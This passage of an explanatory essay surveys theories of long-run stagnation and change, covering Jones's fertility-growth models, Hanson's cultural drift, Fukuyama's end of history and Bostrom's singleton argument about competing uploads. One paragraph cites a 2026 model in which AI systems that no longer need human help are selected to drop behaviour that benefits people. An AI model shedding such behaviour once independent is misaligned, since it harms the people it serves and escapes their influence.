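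If the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, all future people together will do as much thinking as today's population would do in 200 years, because 1/0.005 is 200. At today's growth rate of, say, 1% a year, that much thinking multiplies income by e^(0.01 × 200), or about 7.4, after which income stops rising.

Few people would notice the slowdown as it happened. After a century, income would be 2.2 times today's level, compared with 2.7 times if the population had stayed constant. Income would take about 250 years to complete half of its total rise, and by then a population that started at 10 billion would be below 3 billion.

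This version is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that ideas are as easy to find as ever. Jones's second version makes the growth rate of knowledge proportional to *N*^λ / *A*^β, where *A* is the stock of knowledge. A λ below 1 means that researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and a positive β means that each further advance is harder. Final income is then today's income multiplied by:

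(1 + *g* / (γη))^(γ/λ), where γ = λ/β

Jones takes his values from case studies by Bloom and colleagues, which suggest a β of about 3 if λ is 1, or about 2 if λ is 0.75. The table applies both pairs of values to several fertility levels, assuming 1% growth today, 30-year generations and a replacement level of 2.1.

| Births per woman | Yearly fall in population | Final income if ideas stay equally easy to find | Final income if ideas get harder to find |
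|---|---|---|---|
| 1.95 | 0.25% | 55 times today's | 2.4 to 3.4 times |
| 1.8 | 0.5% | 7.4 times | 1.9 to 2.5 times |
| 1.55 | 1% | 2.7 times | 1.6 to 1.9 times |
| 1.2 | 1.9% | 1.7 times | 1.4 to 1.6 times |

If the population holds steady instead, growth in the first version continues at 1% a year forever. In the second it slows but never ends, and income reaches 3 to 5 times today's level after 1,000 years and 7 to 14 times after 10,000. A managed world that kept births at replacement would therefore not have to stagnate, though its progress might be too slow to notice in a lifetime.

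The model treats everyone as equally likely to have ideas, but a shrinking world could for a time send a larger share of its people into research, especially from countries that are still poor. Better education could also help, but Jones argues that it can't indefinitely make up for having fewer people, since each generation starts from nothing and spends a limited time at school. A growing supply of machines per person is also unlikely to keep incomes rising, because machines and buildings wear out at 3% to 5% a year, faster than the population would fall.

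Jones, however, assumes that knowledge is never lost. If it decayed at a steady rate, living standards would eventually fall. He cites the economist Michael Kremer on Tasmania, where the stock of technology declined over thousands of years, and on nearby Flinders Island, where a small population died out. Kremer doubted that such losses matter much for the world as a whole, but a world of a few million people would be more like Tasmania than today's world is.

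In another version of the model, Jones lets people choose how many children to have. Parents ignore the benefit that their children's ideas bring to strangers, so they have fewer children than would be best for everyone. A government could correct this with subsidies, but only if it acted in time. Once knowledge is very large relative to the number of people, a few more researchers add almost nothing, and even an ideal planner lets the population dwindle. With Jones's preferred numbers, this point comes when productivity growth falls to about 0.1% a year, which would take roughly 240 years starting from 1%. The threshold depends heavily on how much people are assumed to value children for their own sake, but in this model a long delay could lock in low fertility.

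### Machines as researchers

Jones calls his result a possibility rather than a forecast, and he thinks artificial intelligence is one reason it might not hold. If machines can look for ideas, growth depends on the combined number of people and machines. In the simple model, if machines permanently did a tenth as much research as today's population does, growth would settle at 0.1% a year instead of falling to zero, and income would double about every 700 years. If the number of machines kept rising, growth might not slow at all. But if some part of research still needed a person, the shrinking population would continue to hold growth back.

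Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the percentages come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. In July, Kirgis and colleagues independently tested AI agents on questions from unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

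Jones mentions another possible escape: medicine might reduce mortality to zero, so that the population could grow even with few births. Both escapes are a problem for anyone who hopes to preserve the human condition. People who did not die of disease or old age would easily pass Bostrom's threshold for posthumanity, and a world in which machines did most of the thinking might also be heading towards a post-human transition.

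### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Jones takes low fertility as given, while Hanson tries to explain it. In his essay *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), Hanson argues that low fertility is one symptom of a wider problem he calls *cultural drift*.

A farmer can try a new plough on his own, and his neighbours will soon see whether it works. But a family that alone departs from its society's norms about when to marry, what earns respect or how long to stay at school is worse off for it. Because these norms are shared, they mostly improve only when societies with better ones outgrow or outlast the rest. This selection works only if there are many different societies, bad norms have serious consequences, and norms change slowly enough within each society for selection to keep up.

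Hanson thinks modern life has weakened all of these conditions. Peasants once lived in many local cultures, which merged into national ones, and the world's elites now share much of a single culture. Famine, plague and conquest rarely destroy a society any more. People also admire activists who change norms, so norms change quickly. If ten of 1,000 isolated villages take up a fashion that halves their births, those ten will be nearly empty within a few generations, and the fashion will have almost disappeared. But if all 1,000 villages share one culture, the fashion can spread to all of them, leaving no full village for comparison.

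Hanson calls norms "harmful" when they make a culture less likely to survive and spread, though such norms may suit the people who live by them very well. Early farming perhaps did the reverse, increasing the population but worsening people's health. Someone who cares only about the welfare of people alive today could reasonably welcome smaller families, but the objection is stronger for someone who wants a way of life to last.

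The data on births fit Hanson's theory only loosely. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick examined 236 countries since 1950 and found that country-specific trends now drive fertility down. The trend is negative in 219 of the countries and is not levelling off in any. Recent falls have been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. If cultures were drifting independently, some should have drifted towards larger families. Such a uniform fall suggests either that most of the world now shares one culture, as Hanson believes, or that similar conditions are lowering fertility in different cultures.

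Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick lean towards common conditions as the cause, though they call their explanation a conjecture. In their view, a society built around large organisations and formal credentials makes it hard to have a third child and easy to have none. If drift is the cause, a world with more independent cultures would contain some that kept having children. If common conditions are the cause, many independent cultures might all end up with small families, except for any that refused those conditions.

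### Whether fertile minorities would restore growth

Hanson expects insular religious groups with large families, such as the Amish and Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, to make up most of the world's population as other groups shrink. He compares them to the early Christians in the Roman Empire. Jones also mentions this possibility and cites fertility above seven children per woman among the ultra-Orthodox in recent decades. On this view, fertility eventually recovers because people who want many children pass that wish on to them.

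Arenberg and colleagues, in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022), show that inherited high fertility need not make the population grow in the long run. Inherited fertility raises the average only while the fertile group has enough children and keeps enough of them. If couples in a sect have three children each and 60% of the children stay, each couple leaves 1.8 members in the next generation, and the sect shrinks. Its fertility may also fall over time. A group can be the most fertile in the world and still be below replacement, in which case its share of humanity rises while its numbers fall.

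The Amish easily meet both conditions today, so the argument does not refute Hanson's prediction, but it shows that the prediction depends on a few groups keeping up unusual habits for centuries while their size and wealth change and the society around them shrinks. Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, two of Arenberg's co-authors, make a broader case in *After the Spike* (2025). They report that lifetime births have fallen below 1.9 per woman in 26 countries since 1950, and that none of these countries has since returned to replacement. They see no automatic force that would stabilise the world's population. However, this record covers at most two or three generations, and in that time a minority that starts at 0.1% of the population and doubles every 20 years would barely affect national figures. Hanson's groups could therefore be on course to become the majority even though none of these countries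 has returned to replacement.

Even if they did inherit, knowledge might not start growing again when the population did. In Jones's equation, the number of people is multiplied by α, their productivity at finding ideas. A group that ends schooling at 14 and buys its technology from outsiders would have a low α, and it would have nobody to buy from once the outsiders were gone. Its descendants might well change their minds about education, but they might then also acquire the modern habits that reduced everyone else's births.

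### Whether a stagnant world could last

Stagnation through population decline is not stable, even if nothing else goes wrong. In Jones's model, incomes level off while the population keeps shrinking. At a decline of 0.5% a year, 10 billion people become about 67 million after 1,000 years, and humanity dies out after about 4,600. To last for tens of thousands of years, a stagnant world would have to bring births back to replacement, and on Jones's assumptions its economy would then start to grow again, however slowly.

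MacAskill raises a different danger in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without a rope, who will eventually tire and fall if he stays still. A civilisation that had stopped at the technology of the 1920s would have kept burning fossil fuels with no prospect of clean replacements. A future civilisation might stop when it could easily make deadly pathogens but could not yet defend against them. It would then face the same danger every year until it resumed progress or suffered a catastrophe.

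Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell model a similar idea in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). In their model, the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe, one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, depends on the level of technology and on how much society sacrifices for safety. In one of their arguments, they suppose that humanity must pass through a stage of technology at which the risk is 0.1% a year. If this takes 200 years, the total risk is about 18%. At half the speed, the risk is 33%, and if humanity stays at that stage for 5,000 years, it is more than 99%.

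They also argue that a richer society will sacrifice more for safety, because people who already have plenty gain little from consuming more and place a higher value on their lives. Under good policy, risk may therefore rise at first and later fall. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Faster growth would bring the safer period sooner. If growth stopped partway, humanity might be left near the top of the curve. This is more likely if income will only double again, as in Jones's less optimistic version, than if it will rise 7.4-fold.

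Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that faster growth can increase total risk if policy is bad enough, or if the danger comes from inventing new technologies rather than from their continued existence. An experiment that might destroy the world is equally dangerous whether humanity reaches it early or late. If most of the danger comes from such experiments, a society that stopped before reaching them would be safer than one that continued.

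The argument for growth also assumes that a safer stage exists. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, report the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people who expect extinction risk to fall permanently have hardly argued for it. They illustrate the stakes with Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that chance stayed the same every century, it would add up to 84% over 1,000 years, and neither growth nor stagnation would give humanity a long future.

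Jebari and Adler themselves expect the risk to fall for political reasons. They think states will form a world system of governance within a century or two, either a single state or a looser union that can settle disputes. Such a system would make wars between great powers less likely and remove the pressure to race for dangerous weapons. They point to the Soviet biological weapons programme, which could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox and accidentally released anthrax in 1979. A world system would also help countries cooperate against pandemics.

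If they are right, a stagnant world could become safer without inventing anything, and MacAskill's argument is somewhat weaker. But their remedy works best against dangers from rivalry between states, and would do less about a small group that could make a pathogen by itself. The risk would also stay low only as long as the world system worked. If global institutions decay as Hanson fears, a shrinking population would have fewer and fewer people to repair them.

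## Fukuyama's end of history and why he qualified it

A shrinking population could end economic growth over several centuries. The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that another kind of progress, the search for the best political system, might already be over. In *Have We Reached the End of History?* (1989), written months before the Berlin Wall fell, he suggested that liberal democracy might be "the final form of human government", which would mean that humanity has already found a political system that could last.

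Fukuyama used "history" as the philosophers Hegel and Marx had, to mean a single process in which societies pass through a series of systems, from slavery through monarchy and aristocracy, towards a final one. Marx expected that final system to be communism. Alexandre Kojève, who taught Hegel's philosophy in Paris in the 1930s, held that the process had ended in 1806, when Napoleon defeated Prussia and the ideals of the French Revolution triumphed. He thought later wars and revolutions only spread those ideals or applied them more fully.

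Fukuyama claimed that no other system would again seem better in principle than liberal democracy to people around the world. He still expected terrorism, ethnic violence and further wars, and he accepted that some democracies might relapse into dictatorship. In 1989 he considered the main alternatives. Defeat had discredited fascism, and communist leaders were abandoning their own principles. An Islamic state had little appeal to non-Muslims, and most nationalist movements wanted independence but had no general plan for organising a society.

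### Science and recognition

In *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992), Fukuyama gives two reasons to expect this outcome. The first is that natural science accumulates, which gives history a direction. Better technology wins wars, so any state that values its independence has to modernise, as Japan did under the Meiji reformers. Technology also creates wealth, but a country that wants it has to educate its people and build a central state. Fukuyama argues that science favours markets because central planning could produce the heavy industry of the 1950s, but not an economy that depends on information and constant invention.

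It does not favour democracy in the same way, since Meiji Japan, Bismarck's Germany and modern Singapore all combined advanced capitalism with authoritarian rule. To explain democracy, Fukuyama turns to the desire for recognition. People want others to acknowledge their worth, and they become angry when others treat them as worth less. Plato traced these feelings to a part of the soul he called *thymos*, or spiritedness.

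Fukuyama takes the rest of the argument from Hegel, who imagined two men fighting to the death for prestige. One gives in out of fear and becomes the other's slave. The slave gets no recognition, and the master gets it only from someone he does not regard as fully human, so neither is satisfied. Aristocratic societies therefore leave everyone dissatisfied. Equal citizenship solves the problem because all citizens recognise each other, and the state confirms their standing by giving them the same rights. As people become richer and better educated, they increasingly demand this equal recognition.

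Fukuyama's argument from science depends partly on competition between states. If every country became a peaceful democracy, no government would need to modernise for fear of its neighbours. The final order would then lose one of the pressures that he thinks produced it.

In *Responses to Fukuyama* (1999), the anthropologist Robin Fox found a different weakness. The 1989 essay followed Hegel in treating people as products of their time, but the argument from recognition depends on a craving that never changes. Fox objected that Fukuyama could not hold both views. If human nature includes one fixed craving, it may well include others, and some might work against democracy.

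### Democracy in 2025

The V-Dem Institute in Sweden tracks democracy with the help of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. Its main index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, civil liberties, the rule of law and limits on the executive. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025 in *Democracy Report 2026*. The number of democracies was 36 in 1975 and peaked at 95 in 2016. Only 31 countries, with 7% of the world's people, are liberal democracies, which combine fair elections with effective checks on the government, down from 45 in 2009. In 2025 the United States ceased to be a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years.

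| How the world average weights countries | Peak of the index | Fall since the peak | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | Same as in 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | Same as in 1978 |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | more than 36% | Lowest in over 50 years |

The weighted averages fell further because several large countries became less democratic. Our World in Data reports that the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India's 1.4 billion people account for most of that drop. Some countries are hard to classify, so the true number of democracies could be from 74 to 95. V-Dem recalculates its figures for all past years in each edition, which makes editions hard to compare. The previous edition counted 29 liberal democracies, according to Democracy Without Borders, so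 the apparent rise to 31 may only reflect a revision.

Fukuyama does not think this decline refutes him. In *Boredom at the End of History, Part I* (2024), he replies that few of democracy's critics can describe a better system. V-Dem counts governments rather than ideas, so its figures cannot prove him wrong. But if no number of failed democracies could count against his thesis, it would be little help in predicting how people will live.

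Fukuyama once made a more testable claim in a newspaper article, *The end of history?* (1999), where he wrote that history would lead the most advanced countries to democracy and markets, so exceptions such as Serbia and Iran mattered little. By that standard, the decline in the United States damages his thesis more than a coup in a poor country does. In *After the "end of history"*, an afterword from 2006, he wrote that countries with incomes above about $6,000 per head tend to develop a middle class that wants a say in government. China is another difficult case for him because it passed that level years ago and V-Dem still puts it in its most autocratic category.

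Permanence is much harder to test. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that a system superior to liberal democracy will appear. There would be about an 80% chance that none had appeared in the 220 years since 1806, so the absence of one so far is unsurprising. Yet at the same rate, one would almost certainly appear within 10,000 years. The recent decline in democracy is also weak evidence that it will disappear. Nord and colleagues call this the third wave of decline, and democracy spread again after the first two. Of the 18 countries now becoming more democratic, ten are reversing an earlier decline.

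### The last man

Fukuyama says he predicted today's discontent in the final chapters of his 1992 book, which many critics never read. They concern the *last man*, Friedrich Nietzsche's contemptuous term for someone who is safe and comfortable and no longer strives for anything. Equal rights satisfy the wish to be treated as an equal, but not the wish to be seen as better than others. People who inherit these rights also have no cause comparable to the fight to win them. Fukuyama wrote that some of them will "struggle for the sake of struggle", and if they live in a peaceful democracy, they will struggle against it. He had already ended his 1989 essay by suggesting that centuries of boredom might restart history.

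Fukuyama's historical example is August 1914. In a passage that UnHerd quotes, he claims that many Europeans were eager for war because civilian life seemed dull and gave them little sense of community. *Modernity, boredom and war* discusses a similar argument by the historian Michael Howard, who thought that rational order would always leave some people dissatisfied, especially the energetic young, and that militant movements gave them an outlet. But most of the countries that went to war in 1914 were monarchies with sharp class divisions, so they are weak evidence of how people behave in an equal society.

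Discontent in today's democracies may also have more ordinary causes than boredom. A reader of Fukuyama's 2024 essay objected that people in poverty or insecure work are a stronger political force than the comfortable and bored. To support the boredom theory, researchers would have to show that people with secure incomes and status turn against democracy even when they have no other grievance.

Tokugawa Japan is partial evidence against the theory, since its warrior class lived without wars for two centuries and did not overthrow the peace out of boredom. Fukuyama mentions in a footnote that Kojève came to think Japan's purely formal arts might show that history had not ended. In an art such as the tea ceremony, people can compete for distinction without harming anyone. However, the samurai also had swords and a hereditary rank above commoners, so their example suggests only that proud people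 can live without war while they are still superior to somebody.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme case than Fukuyama does. Fukuyama's last men still have technical and environmental problems to work on, while Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which machines do every practical task better than people can. Even many leisure activities would lose their purpose, since nobody would need to exercise if a drug had the same effect, or to study if a device could put the knowledge into the brain.

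Bostrom separates the feeling of boredom from whether a life is actually interesting. Technology could remove the feeling by altering the brain. People could give themselves a purpose by adopting artificial goals, such as winning a game whose rules forbid shortcuts. They might also keep some purposes they did not have to invent. For example, a tradition may require people to take part themselves, and a friend may want a present that the giver made by hand.

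Such purposes might keep a political order stable, since stability requires only that few people want to overthrow it. But someone who longs to risk his life for a just cause may find a game a poor substitute. Altering his brain would be more reliable, and milder versions of this already exist. The political philosopher Harvey Mansfield, another contributor to *Responses to Fukuyama*, argued that drugs such as Prozac and Ritalin help create the last man, because people who feel neither joy nor despair have nothing great to gain or lose.

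Here a single society faces the dilemma of the managed future. If human nature stays as it is, restless citizens may destroy the social order. If the society uses technology to make them content, the order may survive, but its citizens will no longer be quite human.

### Why science may restart history

In his 1999 essay "Second Thoughts" and a shorter newspaper article, Fukuyama accepted one criticism, that history cannot end while natural science continues. His case for democracy had relied on the limits of human nature. In a 2002 talk on his book *Our Posthuman Future*, he explained that communism failed because people care far more about family and friends than about strangers. Twentieth-century governments tried and failed to change this with crude tools such as labour camps, but biotechnology might succeed. If a government could make people love strangers as they love their own children,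 communism might work. If it could make them content with a low rank, they might stop demanding equality.

Fukuyama describes four ways in which biology could change politics. Scientists may discover more about the genetic causes of behaviour. Drugs may change mood, memory and self-control. Genetic engineering may do the same, though he thought this would happen much later. Longer lives could slow the replacement of one generation by the next. Since people seldom change their basic outlook after about 30, he expected this to greatly slow innovation and political change, so a medical success could bring society closer to stagnation.

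The fourth is genetic engineering, which he considers the most powerful and potentially the most dangerous. He argues that equal rights rest on the observation that people everywhere are much alike. Thomas Jefferson wrote that nobody is born with a saddle on his back, and nobody is born booted and spurred to ride him. If rich parents could buy genetic advantages for their children, his claim might stop being true. Many people would dispute this argument because they believe that rights do not depend on ability. Still, voters might find equality harder to defend if some groups were far more capable than others.

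In his contribution to *Responses to Fukuyama*, the biologist E. O. Wilson doubted that genetic engineering of humans would go far. He pointed out that most traits depend on many genes and that one gene often affects several traits, so altering genes would have unexpected side effects. He expected people to accept gene therapy and minor enhancement but never to choose to become posthuman.

However, they might not have to make that choice. Suppose each generation of parents accepts an enhancement that raises some ability by a barely noticeable 0.3 standard deviations. After ten generations, the average person would be three standard deviations above today's average, a level that only about one person in 740 now reaches. As with farming, small decisions could lead to a world that nobody had chosen. Fox adds that evolution will continue even under an established political system, so human nature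 could change without biotechnology, though far more slowly.

### Whether a worldwide ban could hold

Fukuyama's answer is to regulate biotechnology, allowing treatments for disease and forbidding attempts to improve the species. He points out that governments already control nuclear weapons and that ethical rules on human experiments slow medical research.

Fukuyama's own examples show how hard it would be to draw this line. He says that some children plainly need Ritalin, but doctors also prescribe it to many others whose need is less clear. The line would probably move as people became used to each new treatment. In 2006 he added that the dangers of biotechnology are harder to prevent than those of nuclear weapons, because biotechnology also offers things people everywhere want, such as long life and freedom from disease.

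National laws can provide some control over gene editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The punishment may have deterred others, but it came after the children were born. Heritable changes spread slowly because an engineered child takes about 20 years to grow up, so governments would have time to react to a violation if they learned of it.

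A ban would also have to hold in nearly every country. Suppose each of 195 countries had a 0.1% chance per year of abandoning it, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would keep it for even ten years is about 14%. One defection might not end the ban, since other countries could apply pressure or refuse to follow. But if enhanced people made better soldiers or scientists, countries that refused would be at a disadvantage. In his argument from science, Fukuyama says that no state that values its independence can ignore a technology with military uses, and this would apply to biotechnology as much as to steamships.

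A world authority could remove that pressure by preventing countries from competing in this way. Fukuyama thinks the practical obstacles to democracy on that scale can't be overcome. He asks who the world would agree to give such power to, and how anyone could use it safely without the institutions that divide and limit power within a state. He expects a patchwork of international bodies instead, which could probably slow the spread of human enhancement but would struggle to prevent it for thousands of years.

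## Bostrom's proposal for one authority that steers evolution

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that humanity might need a single body with power over the whole world, which he calls a singleton. Fukuyama could see no safe way to give one body that power. Bostrom asks what competition would do to a civilisation that avoided every sudden catastrophe. He concludes that if competition favoured beings that had nothing we value, only a singleton could stop them from taking over.

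Bostrom argues against what he calls the "Panglossian view", the belief that evolution will go on producing better forms of life because it has done so until now. If life died out before becoming intelligent on 99.9% of the planets where it began, every observer would still live on one of the other planets and could look back on a long record of success. Our own record could therefore be luck. Even if it isn't, the conditions that rewarded intelligence and consciousness in the past may change. Bostrom thinks there is no strong reason to believe that evolution will or won't go wrong, and he wants to know what people could do if it did.

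### Mindless outsourcers and joyless workers

Bostrom's first scenario begins with *mind uploading*, a hypothetical technology that would scan a brain in fine detail and run a working copy of it on a computer. This copy, or *upload*, could copy itself. Later, engineers learn to connect parts of different minds. An upload that is bad at arithmetic rents an arithmetic module instead of practising, then a language module, and finally an executive module that reads its goals and manages its affairs. Modules that follow a common standard work better together and earn more, so they spread. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking gradually lose out to cheaper producers. In the end there may be no complete minds left, only an enormously productive economy of parts. Bostrom calls this an "uninhabited society" because it contains no conscious beings to benefit from its wealth.

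Bostrom accepts that minds of roughly human size might be the most efficient, for example if a mathematics module worked well only with the language module it had developed alongside. Economists have long studied the similar question of why firms do many things themselves when they could buy every service from outside. But he sees no strong reason to expect that human-sized minds will be the most efficient, since the limits of human brain cells might not apply to modules that anyone can copy and connect.

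In the second scenario, "all work and no fun", minds stay conscious but spend their lives on repetitive work, because those that stop to joke, dance or fall in love produce less. The working minds may not be miserable. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, notes that competition would probably favour minds that like working. Their lives would still lack most of what makes human life worthwhile.

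Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive by helping minds show off their abilities, the way a peacock's tail shows the bird's health. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need. An auditor could inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities more efficiently than by judging its poems. Some displays are also wasteful, such as the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs in north-western America competed by destroying their own wealth.

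Bostrom wants to protect what he calls *eudaemonic* agents, which are conscious and enjoy some activities for their own sake. He thinks it makes no basic moral difference whether a mind runs on brain cells or silicon. His proposal could therefore succeed completely even if a post-human transition left no biological humans. It does more to preserve joy than to keep people in charge.

### Why present preferences may not last

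People who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm or eggs as often as clinics allowed, but hardly anyone does. Evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which were enough to produce large families before contraception. Bostrom calls this mismatch between human desires and present conditions an *evolutionary disequilibrium*. Selection could eventually remove it, for instance by favoring people who instinctively dislike birth control.

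Human populations grow slowly, since a woman can have only about one child a year and the child needs some fifteen years to mature. An upload could make adult copies of itself almost instantly. Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads might double in a few days or less. Average incomes have risen for two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population, but no economy could keep up with unlimited copying. Even a civilisation that spread in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources far more slowly than an exponentially growing population would use them. Unless some authority limited copying, incomes would fall towards subsistence and few uploads could afford a hobby.

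### Dying out and holding a shrinking share

Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which one type can outcompete another. The losing type may run out of resources and die out, or it may survive, even with no drop in numbers, while its share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking.

For example, suppose that "enjoyers" spend part of their income on pleasure, and their wealth grows 2% a year. "Accumulators" reinvest everything, and their wealth grows 3%. At first the enjoyers hold 99% of all wealth and the accumulators 1%. After *t* years:

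accumulators' wealth / enjoyers' wealth = (1/99) × (1.03/1.02)^*t*

The two groups are level when this ratio reaches 1, after ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.02), or about 471 years.

| Years | Accumulators' share of wealth | Enjoyers' wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 100 | 2.6% | 7 times |
| 300 | 16% | 380 times |
| 471 | 50% | 11,000 times |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 400 million times |

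The enjoyers become much richer, but their share of total wealth shrinks to a tiny fraction. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the accumulators would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. That judgement depends on caring about the total amount of good in the universe. Someone who only wanted a particular community to survive might accept a tiny share, as the Amish do.

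But a tiny share may not be safe either. Growth like that in the table cannot continue for long on limited resources. If total wealth were fixed and the shares changed in the same way, the enjoyers' share would fall from 99% to about 0.6% in 1,000 years. Bostrom also doubts that they could stop much stronger neighbours from taking what remained.

### Taxes and subsidies instead of prevention

One solution would be to prevent harmful types from appearing. Bostrom thinks an advanced society could largely eliminate copying errors by checking each copy against the original before running it. But new types can also arise when minds learn, add abilities or combine modules in unexpected ways. To prevent this, a government might have to forbid all individual experiments and social change, and Bostrom considers such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself. Prevention would also come too late, because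 some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if they could, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. He would reserve bans for clear dangers, such as building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

Bostrom prefers to change which types of agent succeed. Laws and customs already affect this in every society. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise complete, conscious minds, so that outsourcing would continue only where it was most useful. Machines without consciousness could remain, and might even help conscious minds by increasing total wealth.

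In the example, a tax on a third of the accumulators' growth would reduce it from 3% to 2% and hold each group's share of wealth constant. At the start, the tax would take only 0.01% of the world's wealth each year. If the government waited until the accumulators held half of all wealth, the same tax would take 0.5%, and the accumulators would be rich enough to resist it. The government would also have to tell accumulators from enjoyers, which would be hard because accumulators would have a reason to pose as enjoyers and no one yet has a reliable test of whether a machine is conscious.

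A subsidy may also lose its effect as its recipients become independent. In the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), AI systems that depend on human help gain an advantage by benefiting people. If they become able to grow without that help, selection can eliminate the beneficial behaviour. Selection may also eliminate the human behaviour that sustains it.

Bostrom doubts that a free market would be enough for people who value enjoyment to pay for it themselves without a subsidy, partly because governments may not enforce property rights perfectly. Powerful accumulators could steal from enjoyers or lobby for unfair laws, and nobody yet owns the resources of outer space.

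Preferences may also change. Suppose the tax keeps both groups growing at the same rate, but each year 0.1% of the enjoyers' wealth passes to heirs who become accumulators, and none passes back. The enjoyers' share would halve in about 690 years. As a partial remedy, Bostrom suggests that uploads could give a trusted earlier copy of themselves the power to reverse changes the original would have rejected.

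Finally, the market provides too little of anything that benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. A million people may all want enjoyers to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution will hardly matter and spends the money on something else, so the enjoyers disappear.

### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could do it

A single country could tax its own accumulators, but the same process would then occur between countries. Suppose a country with such a tax holds 99% of the world's wealth and grows 2% a year, while an untaxed rival made up of accumulators holds 1% and grows 3%. The rival catches up after the same 471 years. At 2.1% growth, it would need about 4,700 years, which is still short by the standards of a managed future. A government that foresaw this might abolish its tax long before then. A singleton could keep the tax because no outside power would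 gain from its slower growth.

Bostrom's term "singleton" covers a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforce. Bostrom (1998) had already explained in an online discussion that a singleton could contain many independent minds. This breadth makes his claim easier to defend, since the strong treaties that Assadi offers as an alternative to world government might also count as a singleton. A region that could defend itself cheaply would not count, but it could keep its own customs without controlling anyone else. Its share of the world's wealth would still shrink if its rivals grew faster.

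Bostrom thinks war might also produce a singleton. Advanced minds might be able to commit permanently to an alliance, and if such an alliance won, it would rule the world. Enjoyers who joined the winning side early might be secure forever. He considers war a wasteful and risky way to create something that people could create directly.

### Whether patient enjoyers could win without protection

The main reply to Bostrom is that a civilisation that values happiness can postpone it. In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to settle the universe at the same time. One wants to create happy lives and the other only wants to expand. The first can expand almost as fast as the second if it waits to create happy lives until it has reached the most distant galaxies within range. Its spacecraft would have to carry instructions for this later change, which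 Shulman suggests might slow them by one part in a trillion. That would put them a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years.

Even this tiny handicap would eventually matter in an infinite universe, but the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race has to end. Shulman adds that digital instructions are much easier to copy accurately than genes.

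Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues more generally that natural selection favours patience instead of selfishness. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources now, whether they hope to fill it with happy people or with copies of themselves. The accumulators in the example gain ground because they save, whatever they are saving for. If the enjoyers stopped spending, their wealth would also grow 3% a year, and they would keep their 99% share.

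Christiano believes that people's selfish wishes mostly concern the near future, while their wishes for the distant future are more often altruistic. Society would therefore probably become much more altruistic as patient people gained influence. He gives two reasons why this has not happened. Animals do not plan far ahead, so evolution gave them direct urges to eat and reproduce. People also cannot pass on their values reliably, so even a foundation's values drift as it hires new staff. Machines that could plan over long periods and copy their goals exactly would overcome both obstacles.

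This reply therefore requires technology about as advanced as that in Bostrom's scenarios. Christiano agreed with a reader that people's values could change in important ways during the transition to intelligent machines. He expected humanity to handle this, but put the chance above 50% and below 90%. The reader also doubted that minds with stable values could compete with other kinds. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run. The reader answered that the stable minds people could build in time might still be too inefficient to survive competition, even if one could survive as a singleton.

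The patient enjoyers also need to know when they can stop saving. If they saved for 10,000 years before spending, accumulators with 1% of the wealth would again catch up in 471 years. Patience solves the problem only if all territory eventually has owners who can defend it, so that competition ends. Hanson, responding to Shulman, accepted the argument for those who could wait but said that waiting would take great foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it might be easier to program patience into a spacecraft than to find it in a person.

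### Hanson's race for the stars

Hanson had studied this kind of race earlier. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models settlers who travel to a star, build a colony and launch more ships from it. He assumes that their values vary, that colonies make their own decisions and that the first ship to reach a star gets to keep it. If this goes on for long enough, the settlers at the frontier are those whose ancestors travelled at the highest average speed they could sustain. They have followed the strategy that maximises

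*x* / *T*, as long as *G* is at least 1

where *x* is the distance from one colony to the next, *T* is the time between founding them, and *G* is the average number of new colonies that each colony founds.

If one ship in 100 survives the journey, a colony that waits until it can launch 1,000 ships will found ten new colonies. A colony that launched as soon as it had 100 ships would found only one, but its ships would arrive sooner, and its descendants would lead the expansion. Selection keeps favoring earlier launches until *G* falls to 1 and settlers are using all their spare growth to gain speed. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves most of the slow-burning trunks.

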